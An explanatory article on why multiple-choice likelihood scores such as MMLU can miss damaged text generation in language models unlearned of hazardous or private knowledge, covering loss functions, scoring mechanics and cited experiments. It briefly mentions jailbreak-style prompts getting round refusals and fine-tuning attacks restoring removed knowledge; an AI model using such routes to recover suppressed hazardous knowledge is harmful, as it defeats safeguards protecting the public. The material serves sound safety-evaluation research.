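# Why multiple-choice likelihood scores miss damage to text generation in unlearned language models

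## What does it mean to say that an unlearned model kept its abilities?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The usual evidence that a model kept the rest is its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) removed the same historical facts from one model by two methods, and both resulting models scored 57.7% on MMLU. One still wrote almost as well as the original, while the other repeated itself so heavily that it was barely usable.

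### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. Given a text $x$, the network computes one number for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit, $u_v$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_\theta(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_w e^{u_w}}$$

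Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

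A tester can use an unlearned model in two ways. The first is to give it a finished text and read off the probabilities it assigns, which doesn't require the model to write anything. The second is free-form generation, where the model writes token by token and an early mistake becomes part of the text it has to continue.

### Why people unlearn, and what they optimise

People want to remove information from models for several reasons. A model may have memorised private information that someone has a legal right to have erased, or copyrighted passages. It may also contain information that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the offending data would solve the problem, but is too expensive in practice.

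Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers have found prompts that get round the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning hazardous knowledge makes a model safer even when such an attack succeeds, because the model has little dangerous information to reveal. They acknowledge that unlearning can also remove useful knowledge, since much scientific knowledge helps defenders as well as attackers, especially in cybersecurity.

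An experimenter starts from two collections of data. The forget set holds the material whose influence should go, and the retain set holds material on which behaviour should stay the same. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model unlearns the forget set $D_f$. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as the model gets worse on the retain set $D_r$ or departs from its earlier behavior on that set. The weight $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much forgetting the experimenter will give up to avoid that damage.

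The retain loss covers only the texts in the retain set, which in some well-known experiments are Wikipedia articles. Following instructions and holding a conversation are different tasks from predicting encyclopedia text, so the model keeps those abilities only to the extent that the protection carries over. The retain loss does not measure this, so it has to be tested separately.

### The methods

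Unlearning methods differ mostly in the forget loss. The simplest choice is gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction error on the forget set instead of lowering it as ordinary training would. That error has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it long after the knowledge is gone, and the model often collapses. GradDiff (gradient difference) combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

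*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO as a drop-in replacement for the gradient-ascent loss. It borrows from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO has no preferred answers and treats every forget text as a rejected one. Its loss, averaged over the forget set, is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

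where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ is a constant. Once the model gives the text a much lower probability than the original did, the loss approaches zero and the pressure fades. SimNPO (simple NPO) drops the comparison with the original model and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer instead.

Li and colleagues proposed RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that later layers build on. It pushes the activations at one layer towards a large vector in a fixed random direction on forget texts, and keeps activations close to their original values on retain texts. TAR (tampering attack resistance) builds on RMU with meta-learning, which trains the model against simulated attacks so that a later user cannot easily train the knowledge back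 in.

Another group of methods trains the model to give a particular kind of response. IDK, short for "I don't know", trains it to answer forget questions with refusals in varied wordings. DPO can do the same, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. JensUn, the method of Singh and colleagues, trains towards a fixed refusal ("No idea") on the forget set and towards the original model's probabilities on the retain set. It measures both gaps with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded distance between probability distributions. ELM (erasing via language modeling) aligns the model's outputs with those of a reference model given a prefix such as "As a novice in bioweapons".

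### What the benchmarks ask models to forget

Researchers mostly draw their forget sets from a few shared benchmarks. TOFU consists of questions about invented authors, so experimenters first have to train the model on them. MUSE uses news articles and books, and starts with a similar round of training. It tests whether the unlearned model completes passages word for word, answers questions about them, or reveals that they were in its training data. Fan and colleagues found that this preparatory training alone causes a substantial drop in instruction following. On these benchmarks, the model is therefore already damaged before unlearning starts, which makes it harder to say what unlearning preserved.

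RWKU avoids the problem by targeting famous people whom the model already knows. It also tests retained abilities more broadly than most benchmarks, covering reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall, general knowledge and repetitiveness. Singh and colleagues built a smaller set, LPF (Less Prominent Facts), for their own experiments. It has 100 forget questions on five niche historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and 500 retain questions on related events.

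The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Its questions test knowledge close to what is hazardous but leave out the most sensitive parts. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 3,668 questions in its ICML version and 4,157 in another, all multiple-choice with four options. This format strongly influenced how people measured whether unlearned models kept their other abilities.

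### How MMLU became the default retain test

MMLU predates this line of work. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to measure how much a model had learned from its training text across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected 15,908 questions, many from practice material for real examinations. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25%. The largest GPT-3 model reached 43.9%, and the team estimated expert performance at about 89.8%.

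Hendrycks and colleagues knew of proposals to grade models on text they had written, but decided against it because generated text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric. MMLU therefore deliberately leaves out writing so that its scores are easy to compute and hard to dispute. This was reasonable for their comparison because the models had been trained in the ordinary way and nobody had since tried to remove anything from them.

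In 2024 Li and colleagues tested unlearned models on both WMDP and MMLU. This was convenient because both tests have four options and the same software can score them the same way. A good unlearned model should fall towards 25% on WMDP and stay level on MMLU. Some MMLU subjects are also closely related to the forgotten ones, so the test could be used to check whether unlearning had damaged nearby knowledge. RMU preserved general biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that it forgets too much.

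Li and colleagues ran MT-Bench as well as MMLU, because they held that an unlearned model should also keep its general conversational and assistant abilities. In MT-Bench, a model answers multi-turn conversational prompts and a second language model, the judge, marks the answers. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing how fine-tuning affects safety, the judge gives marks from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance and coherence, and the final score is the average over all prompts. Li and colleagues obtained the following results on Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters.

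| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| After LLMU | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| After SCRUB | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| After SSD | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| After RMU | 57.1 | 7.10 |

LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retain data; SCRUB and SSD are earlier methods that served as baselines. The LLMU model's MT-Bench score of 1.00 is the lowest possible, so the judge rated all of its answers as nearly useless. The same model still scored almost 20 points above guessing on MMLU. SCRUB scored 10.5 points higher than SSD on MMLU but about four points lower on MT-Bench. The paper's results therefore showed from the start that the two kinds of test can disagree. This mattered little at the time because the paper's case was for RMU, which lowered both scores only slightly.

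Many later papers kept the MMLU column and dropped the other. Fan and colleagues tabulate how researchers had tested twelve unlearning methods. Seven have results on WMDP, all with multiple-choice retain scores. Only RMU, ELM and a variant of RMU with adversarial training also have free-form retain scores there. For the other four, SimNPO, TAR and two hardened versions of NPO, the only WMDP evidence that abilities survived is multiple choice. The table covers only a selection of methods, and three of those four do have free-form results on TOFU or MUSE. Relying on multiple choice alone seems mainly confined to work on hazardous knowledge, which is also where a developer would most want to release the resulting model to the public.

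One exception was *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), which kept both MMLU and MT-Bench and added perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. After the researchers used LLMU to remove WMDP's biology material from Llama-3-8B, MMLU fell from 65.1% to 51.2% and MT-Bench from 8.07 to 5.17. The final scores are just above 50% and 5 partly because the researchers searched through training checkpoints until they found one that exceeded both thresholds.

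They also report that Zephyr-7B's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 7.90 to about two billion after LLMU was applied with a broader biology dataset, even though the model met the same two thresholds, one on a multiple-choice test and one on a conversation test. A model that gave every token an equal chance would have a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, in the tens of thousands, so this model predicted the text far worse than uniform guessing would.

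Researchers still use MMLU partly because they need to compare new results with old ones. Singh and colleagues report it "mainly for backward comparability" and advise against using it to test whether a model is still useful.

### Two claims under one phrase

"The model kept its abilities" can mean two different things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for the other.

The first claim is that the model, given a question and its listed answers, still assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the others. Option-likelihood scoring, the usual way to mark MMLU, tests this without having the model generate any text.

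The second claim is that the model still writes usable answers. That means its replies to questions and instructions are coherent, complete and relevant, and correct where there is a fact to get right. Only free-form generation can test this. A reply may run to hundreds of tokens, and the model selects each one from its entire vocabulary based on the tokens before it. The first claim concerns only how the model ranks four candidates in a text that someone else wrote.

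Which claim matters depends on what the model is for. A researcher who wants to know whether unlearning virology also erased genetics can learn a good deal from rankings. A company that plans to use the model as a chatbot needs the second claim, and a direct way to check it is to compare the unlearned model's answers with the original's. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge model prefers the unlearned model's answer, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means parity. The two models that both scored 57.7% on MMLU had win rates of 0.48 and 0.10.

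## How does a model get a multiple-choice score without writing anything?

Researchers commonly compute MMLU and WMDP scores with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing program from the research group EleutherAI. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), for example, uses it to find the most probable option for each WMDP question, and counts the question as correct if that option is the right answer. According to the harness's documentation page *Concepts & Architecture*, a `generate_until` task has the model write until it reaches a stop sequence, whereas a `multiple_choice` task only computes a log-probability for each answer option. MMLU is normally a `multiple_choice` task.

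### From question to score

The harness first turns each question into a prompt. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) gives the template it used for both WMDP and MMLU. Filled in with a made-up question, it looks like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
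D. Earth
Answer:
```

The text stops after "Answer:", where an answer should come. The harness makes four copies and adds a space and a different option letter to each, from "A" to "D". It runs the model on these texts and reads off the probability of the added part. It never has the model continue the text itself.

An option can be longer than one token. If $x$ is the prompt and option $i$ consists of the tokens $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,\ell_i}$, the option's score is the sum of their log-probabilities, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer:

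$$s_i = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell_i} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_i s_i$$

Adding the log probabilities ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. Accuracy is the share of questions on which $\hat{y}$ is the correct option.

In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) run a mathematics exam on the harness and point out that this calculation uses teacher forcing. The model predicts each token of an option from the option's own earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. They also give good reasons for scoring this way. A model that writes its answer may give the right letter in a sentence that the marking program cannot parse, and the answer may change with the settings used to pick tokens. Ranking probabilities avoids both problems and gives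 the same result every time.

For each option, the harness receives the log-probability and a yes-or-no flag. The flag records whether greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, would have produced that option, so it would reveal a model that writes something else. In the source code of lm-evaluation-harness, however, multiple-choice accuracy depends only on the log-probabilities. The flag determines the result only in tasks with a single continuation to check.

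### Letters, full answers and length

In the usual MMLU task, the harness scores the answer letters rather than the text of the answers. The documentation's *prompt formats* page lists MMLU under `mcqa`, which labels the choices A to D, as in the original test. Each letter is a single token, so the result on a question depends on only four of the tens of thousands of logits the network computes at the end of the prompt. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* takes those four logits and picks the largest.

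The `cloze` format scores the text of each answer without a label, so "Mercury" competes with "Venus". Length then matters, because every further token multiplies in another probability, and long answers tend to come out less likely than short ones. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* sets out the usual ways of handling this:

| Variant | Score of option $i$ | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
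| Raw sum | $s_i$ | The harness, as `acc` |
| Per token | $s_i / \ell_i$ | The GPT-3 paper, in most tasks |
| Per byte | $s_i / b_i$, where $b_i$ is the option's length in bytes | The harness, as `acc_norm` |
| Relative to no prompt | $s_i$ minus the option's log-probability without the prompt | The GPT-3 paper, in three tasks |

The harness leaves out the per-token version because models split text into tokens differently, so under it two models could give every string the same probability and still get different scores. On lettered questions, `acc` and `acc_norm` give the same result because the four letters are equally long.

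Scoring letters and scoring full answers can lead to different conclusions. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tests fine-tuning attacks, which try to bring back the removed knowledge through further training. The attacks restored the original model's accuracy when the researchers scored the most probable letter, but there was no similar recovery when they scored the average log-probability of the answer text.

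### Solved examples and the missing chat template

The original MMLU program also puts five solved questions before the one it is testing, as *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) notes. This is called a five-shot prompt. The examples show the model that a single letter follows "Answer:", and a person chatting with the model would not normally provide that help.

The prompt often doesn't look like a conversation either. Developers train chat models on dialogues in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins, and a chat template adds those markers. The harness leaves the template out unless the tester switches it on, according to its documentation on *entry points*. Switching it on also removes the space between the prompt and the option, according to the page on *chat templates*, so the token that the harness scores may change. The harness cannot run tasks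 such as MMLU through a chat-completion interface, according to its notes on API models. An MMLU score for an unlearned chat model may therefore measure how well it completes an exam paper in a format that few of its users would send.

### How a model can break without losing a point

Suppose the original model, at the end of the prompt above, gives the four letters the probabilities in the first column of the table below and spreads the remaining 0.03 over the rest of its vocabulary. Unlearning then damages the model so that each letter's probability falls to a hundredth of its original value and one junk token has all the remaining probability.

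| | Original model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| B (correct) | 0.80 | 0.0080 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Outside the list | 0.03 | 0.9903 |
| Option mass (A to D together) | 0.97 | 0.0097 |
| Answer that the harness records | B | B |
| What greedy decoding writes | B | junk |

B is ten times as likely as C in both columns, so both models are marked correct. If this happened on every question, accuracy would not change. With ordinary random sampling, the original model would write "B" in 80 of 100 attempts, while the damaged model would write it in fewer than 1 of 100.

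This is possible because the softmax function divides by a total taken over the whole vocabulary. Raising the logit of a junk token increases that total but doesn't change the letters' logits, so all four letter probabilities shrink by the same factor $c$. Each option's log-probability changes by $\log c$, and the ranking stays the same. The junk token in the example needs a logit only about 4.8 above that of B, and its logit could rise much further without lowering the model's multiple-choice score. Researchers have measured the logits of unlearned models to find out whether unlearning has this effect.

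The cancellation is exact for letters and for any raw sum, but not for length-normalised scores of full answers, because the same loss is then divided by different lengths. A hundredfold drop in probability lowers the score of a five-byte answer by 0.92 per byte and that of a twenty-byte answer by only 0.23, so a shorter answer that was ahead may fall behind. `acc_norm` can therefore change when `acc` would not, although the change has more to do with answer length than with how well the model writes.

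Accuracy also doesn't depend on how far the top option leads. If B fell from 0.80 to 0.09 while the other letters stayed the same, it would still beat C at 0.08. Option mass would then be 0.26, and nearly three quarters of the probability would be on text that the harness doesn't score.

In a lettered task, the harness scores one token and stops, so the result doesn't reflect what the model would write after its answer. A model that would write "B" and then repeat it until it ran out of space gets the same score as one that would write "B" and explain why Mercury's year is so short. Scoring the full answer text adds a few tokens, but teacher forcing supplies them in advance, so a tendency to loop or drift off has little chance to develop.

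### Option mass

The idea behind option mass comes from a concern that multiple-choice scores underrate healthy models. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, discuss a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option listed is "whirlpool bath". A language model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", an equally good answer that isn't listed, which leaves less for "whirlpool bath". They also found that unhelpful answers such as "I don't know" often have a high probability. They correct for the disadvantage of rare wordings by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a short neutral phrase such as "the answer is:", a method similar to the one in the last row of the table of variants.

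Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, wanted to measure how much probability goes missing in this way. They added up the probabilities of all the listed options, which is the option mass:

$$M(x) = \sum_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

They also worked out when the missing probability cannot matter. Let $\hat{y}$ be the most probable option and $y_2$ the runner-up. Synonyms outside the list cannot have changed the result if

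$$1 - M(x) < p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) - p_\theta(y_2 \mid x)$$

because the runner-up would still lose even if all the missing probability belonged to it. The original model in the worked example passes easily, with 0.03 against a lead of 0.72. The damaged model fails, with 0.9903 against 0.0072. Its correct answer rests on a ranking within less than one per cent of its probability.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then tested six models, including several versions of GPT-3, on three multiple-choice exams. One experiment measured the effects of the question and the list of options separately. On MMLU, with neither in the prompt, the models gave the options practically no probability. Showing the options alone raised average option mass to 67%, but accuracy only went from 24% to 30%. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points and option mass by only 3. The list mainly makes the model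 more likely to produce one of the options, while the question mainly affects which one it ranks highest. Training could plausibly make a model less likely to produce any of the options without changing which one it ranks highest.

The two measures also did not consistently move together when the team varied the prompt. On MMLU, the rank correlation between option mass and accuracy ranged from −0.84 for two of the models to 1.00 for another, so each measure is a poor guide to the other. The experiment doesn't show what unlearning does, because it used old models that had not been through unlearning.

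Low option mass does not prove that a model is damaged. Two of the six models did best with prompts that left out the options, which is also where their option mass was lowest. A healthy chat model might put most of its probability on "The" because it is about to write "The answer is B". It therefore makes sense to compare the unlearned model with the original on the same prompt. The lettered format helps because all six models put nearly 100% of their probability on the letters after seeing one solved example, so a large fall from that level would be hard to explain by synonyms. However, the five examples in a standard MMLU prompt may also push a damaged model back towards the letters and hide some of the damage. Calculating option mass takes almost no extra computation, since the harness already has the four log-probabilities and a tester only has to convert them to probabilities and add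 them up.

A model's multiple-choice answers can depend heavily on which options are listed. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP's biology questions and ranked all five by the probability of their text. The original model chose the new option on 12.4% of questions, compared with 62.5% after unlearning with RMU and 94.2% after NPO. The usual four-option test would have recorded one of A to D every time, although the NPO model chose those on fewer than 6% of questions when the fifth option was available. Even the five-option test makes the NPO model look better than it is. The model usually ranks a polite refusal first, but when it has to write, it often produces gibberish or rows of slashes and asterisks.

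### Why a broken model still scores about 25%

The harness records the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so every question gets an answer. It finds that letter with NumPy's `argmax`, which returns the first position in a tie, so a model that gave all four letters exactly the same probability would be scored as answering "A" every time. Answers chosen without any relation to the question will be right about a quarter of the time.

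This floor comes from the scoring method rather than the questions. Raimondi and colleagues could not access the probabilities of commercial models such as GPT-5, so they had those models write a label in a fixed format and marked any other output as wrong. A model that writes only junk scores zero under that rule.

In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several methods to remove WMDP's biology material from Zephyr-7B, then had a judge model score the responses from 0 to 10. On MMLU questions, the models unlearned with gradient ascent and GradDiff both received 0.00 for readability, specificity and logic. Both still scored 26.89% on MMLU under the standard metric.

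The two scores are identical to the last digit, which is suspicious. The two models also tied on the WMDP biology questions, at 24.04%. When the team removed the cybersecurity material instead, three methods tied at 25.71% on MMLU. Separately trained models would be unlikely to match this closely if their choices still depended on the questions. The simplest explanation is that they all pick the same letter almost every time. Such a model scores whatever share of the questions has that letter as its answer, which need not be exactly 25%. A score one or two points above 25% is therefore not evidence that the model kept any knowledge.

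The guessing floor also makes partial losses look smaller than they are. In experiments by Li and colleagues, LLMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score from 58.1% to 44.7%. That is a loss of 23% of the raw score, but 40% of the margin above the 25% expected from guessing.

On the forget set, a score near 25% counts as success, and a model that responds to every question with the same gibberish also scores near 25%. In the cases above, the drop in MMLU reveals the failure, because that score has fallen to chance too. But MMLU misses the damage when a model can no longer write coherently and still ranks the answer letters as it did before.

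### Moving the correct answer

Liao and colleagues also tested directly whether such scores depend on knowledge. They measured "unlearning performance" on WMDP as one minus accuracy, so higher is better, and then moved correct answers from position A to position D. The models and the facts being tested stayed the same, but GradDiff's unlearning performance rose from 76.0 to 100, and gradient ascent also reached 100.

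Liao and colleagues explain that these models produce nearly the same gibberish for every input, with nearly the same probabilities for the four letters and a strong bias towards A. This is consistent with the scores, because a model that always picks A is right whenever A is the answer, here on about 24% of the questions, and never right once those answers have moved to D. Liao and colleagues also suggest that the original order had inflated accuracy because most of the correct answers were in position A. That explanation seems unnecessary, since 24% is about what a model would score by always picking the same letter if the correct answers were spread evenly. By the same logic, moving every correct answer to A would raise the accuracy of a model that always picks A to 100%.

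Raimondi and colleagues list resistance to answer order as one advantage of ranking options by probability. This holds when the prompt contains only the question and the program scores each answer's text separately, because the order then never reaches the model. It does not hold for lettered questions like those in MMLU.

Some sensitivity to answer order is normal. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* randomly shuffled the four answers to each MMLU question and found that accuracy can fall even in models that had not been unlearned. A random shuffle would barely change the score of a model that always picks A, since about a quarter of the correct answers would still be at A. Revealing that bias requires a systematic change, like the move from A to D.

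## What does unlearning do to generation that a ranking of options does not show?

Real unlearning can produce something close to the earlier hypothetical model that ranks the letters correctly but writes junk. Some of the reasons follow mathematically from the forget losses, and others rest on measurements of a few models. Where the lost probability goes is still partly conjecture.

### Gradient ascent pushes hardest once the token is gone

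Gradient ascent trains the model to give the forget text a lower log-probability. Consider one token $k$ of that text, with logit $u_k$ and probability $p_k$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial u_k} = 1 - p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial u_j} = -p_j \quad (j \neq k)$$

Each training step pushes the logits against these derivatives, lowering the target's logit in proportion to $1 - p_k$ and raising every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. The sizes of these pushes add up to $2(1 - p_k)$. If the model gives the target a probability of 0.98, the total is only 0.04. At 0.001 it is 1.998, and it stays close to 2 however much further the probability falls. Gradient ascent therefore pushes harder as the model loses the fact, and is near full strength when there is nothing left to remove.

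Ordinary training on the same token has the same gradient with the opposite sign. It slows down as it succeeds, because $p_k$ rises towards one. Gradient ascent lowers $p_k$, so it does not slow down in this way.

*Negative Preference Optimization* makes the same argument for a simple linear classifier and treats the effect as the main cause of what it calls catastrophic collapse, where the model writes gibberish. When the researchers used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU's authors, the model came closest to one trained without those authors at the sixth training step, then got drastically worse. Adding a retain loss did not prevent this. Stopping at the right step would help, but the researchers found no clear pattern in when that step occurs.

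*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) traces the problem to a factor of $1/p_k$, where $p_k$ is the token's probability. The factor appears because the gradient of $\log p_k$ is the gradient of $p_k$ divided by $p_k$. It grows as a token becomes less likely, so training concentrates on tokens that the model has already unlearned. In the paper's measurements, the harm each step did to other data mirrored the forgetting in both size and trend. One remedy is to weight each token's loss by its current probability. The total size of the gradient on the logits is then $2p_k(1-p_k)$, which is about 0.002 when $p_k$ is 0.001.

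A retain loss counteracts the damage, but it cannot always outweigh the forget loss. As Singh and colleagues note, prediction error on the retain set cannot fall below zero, while the forget loss of gradient ascent can fall without limit. Suppose a forget token's probability drops from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$. No user would notice, but the forget loss improves by 23. A model that guessed uniformly over 128,000 tokens would have a retain loss of only 11.8 per token. If both losses are averages per token and $\lambda = 1$, the combined objective is better for that model with the forget token at $10^{-20}$ than for a model that predicts the retain set perfectly with the forget token at $10^{-10}$. Training may stop long before that point, but the objective does not rule it out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, cite earlier findings that the gradient-ascent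 term tends to dominate GradDiff's updates.

NPO adds a brake. It multiplies the gradient by a weight that depends on $r$, the forget text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model:

$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

The weight starts at 1 and approaches zero as $r$ does, at a speed that depends on $\beta$. If every token in a twenty-token answer has become ten times less likely, then $r = 10^{-20}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is 0.02, and NPO has almost stopped lowering the answer's probability. With $\beta = 0.01$ the weight is still 0.77. Fan and colleagues tuned $\beta$ between these two values, so the weight may have fallen at very different speeds in two models that both count as NPO. *Negative Preference Optimization* proves that NPO becomes gradient ascent as $\beta \to 0$.

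The same paper proves that, for binary logistic regression, the distance from the original parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The proof assumes forget examples that barely overlap with one another, and a language model is far more complicated than logistic regression. The theorem is a good reason to expect NPO to damage a model more slowly than gradient ascent does, but it doesn't guarantee that the model stays intact.

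These derivations concern logits on the forget texts, whereas a user cares about other texts. The damage can spread because the same parameters produce the logits for both. Li, Wang and colleagues use a formula from earlier work on fine-tuning that splits the effect of one training step into three factors: the push that the loss applies to the forget text's logits, how strongly a change made for one text carries over to another, and the softmax normalisation. A push that never fades can therefore keep changing unrelated answers throughout training. The formula is an approximation that holds only for small steps.

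### The first steps towards a refusal

Methods that train the model to give a fixed refusal do not have a bottomless forget loss. Their risk comes at the start of training instead. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal, for example the "No" of "No idea". Singh and colleagues compare two losses that both pull $q$ towards one. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single correct token equals ordinary prediction error. The second is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence that JensUn uses. They prove that the sizes of the gradients on the logits add up to

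$$\|\nabla_u \text{KL}\|_1 = 2(1-q), \qquad \|\nabla_u \text{JS}\|_1 = q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

| Probability $q$ of the refusal token | KL gradient | JS gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.998 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.216 |
| 0.33 | 1.34 | 0.308 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.067 |

A model that normally answers questions rarely begins with a refusal, so training starts near the top of the table, where the KL gradient is close to its maximum. The retain loss in this comparison measures the distance from the original model's probabilities, so its gradient is exactly zero until the model changes. The first steps under KL therefore move the model a long way with no retain gradient to oppose them. The JS gradient is almost zero at the start and never gets much above 0.31, so the retain loss has time to grow as the model begins to change.

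Singh and colleagues also measured both gradients and the win rate during training. Under KL, the forget gradient was high and the retain gradient low early on, and the win rate dropped sharply and never recovered. Under JS, the two gradients stayed close together and the win rate was stable. The final win rate was 0.36 under KL and 0.48 under JS, although the models' MMLU scores differed by less than half a point.

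The proof covers the gradients, but only this experiment links them to damaged writing. The size of a gradient may also matter less than the lemma suggests. *Negative Preference Optimization* points out that AdamW, a common training algorithm, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. Under AdamW, a gradient of 0.007 therefore does not by itself mean a small first step. The balance between the forget and retain gradients still matters because it determines the step's direction, and this seems the stronger part of the explanation. The argument is also weaker for GradDiff and NPO as Singh and colleagues ran them, because their retain loss was ordinary prediction error on the retain answers, which usually has a nonzero gradient from the first step.

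JS does not remove the imbalance altogether. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forget gradient still dominates early in training and the retain gradient dominates later. The paper introduces a successor, JensUn++, which multiplies the forget loss by the ratio of the two gradients' sizes so that neither term dominates. This adds almost no computation because it uses only the gradients with respect to the logits.

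### Where the probability goes

Probabilities add up to one, so any probability that training removes from the forget token must go to other tokens. *Unlearners Can Lie* notes that gradient ascent can make a token less likely by lowering its logit or by raising the others. The derivatives above show that it does both, and that it raises the logit of the most likely other token the most.

Lowering a token's probability by gradient ascent moves probability from the less likely tokens to the most likely one, and the effect is stronger when the token was already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and derives it for a simplified network. Suppose the forget token has already fallen to a probability of 0.01 and three other tokens have 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. One gradient-ascent step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, changes those three to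 0.56, 0.28 and 0.16. The top token's gain comes mostly from the other two, because the forget token could lose at most 0.01. After five steps the top token has a probability of 0.91.

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) criticises gradient ascent because it raises the scores of all other tokens in a large vocabulary. This is compatible with squeezing, since all three competitors' logits rise in the example, but two rise too little to avoid losing probability. The paper instead proposes a bounded loss that mainly adjusts the forget token and one competing token, which avoids needless changes to the rest.

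The derivation explains how one token can take over, but not which token will do so in a real network. Li, Wang and colleagues conjecture that the probability first goes to rewordings of the forgotten answer, because the model already assigns them high probability. To test this on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, they collected varied answers from the original model, sorted them into three bands by probability, and had a judge model compare their meaning with the original answer. Answers in the most probable band were the closest in meaning. Both gradient ascent and NPO initially made these answers more likely. They stayed likely under NPO, but under gradient ascent their probability later collapsed along with that of everything else.

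Their examples fit this pattern. Asked what language an invented author writes in, the NPO model replied "She mainly writes in English", which still reveals the fact. Asked about the professions of another author's parents, the gradient-ascent model wrote "always" repeatedly. "Always" was almost certainly not one of the original model's preferred answers, so squeezing towards those answers cannot fully explain this output. By then, training had probably changed the parameters so much that the original order of the alternatives no longer affected what the model wrote.

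Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, give a related explanation, which they call the probability seesaw. They removed private information from Llama-2-7B-chat and looked at the five most likely next tokens. In their NPO model, pushing down the original first choice made the second choice the most likely token. If training continues, it pushes down that token too, and then the next, until the probability is on tokens that look random, as happened in their gradient-ascent model. In a smaller Google Gemma model, which originally had one dominant token, pushing that token down spread the probability more evenly over random tokens.

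On this account, fluency suffers because the forget loss only penalises unwanted text and supplies no sensible replacement. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the sensitive tokens in a private answer, but also of the many ordinary words around them that the model needs elsewhere. Xu and colleagues' own method, ReLearn, trains the model on new answers that are relevant but vague. Asked how fans can contact someone, for example, the model should mention "conventional electronic communication channels" rather than the person's email address. The model thus learns to write a whole sentence in response to the questions it is supposed to forget, and the gradient shrinks as it does so. An ordinary sentence should also disrupt the model less than an unusual refusal, since most of its words are already likely under the model, although Xu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

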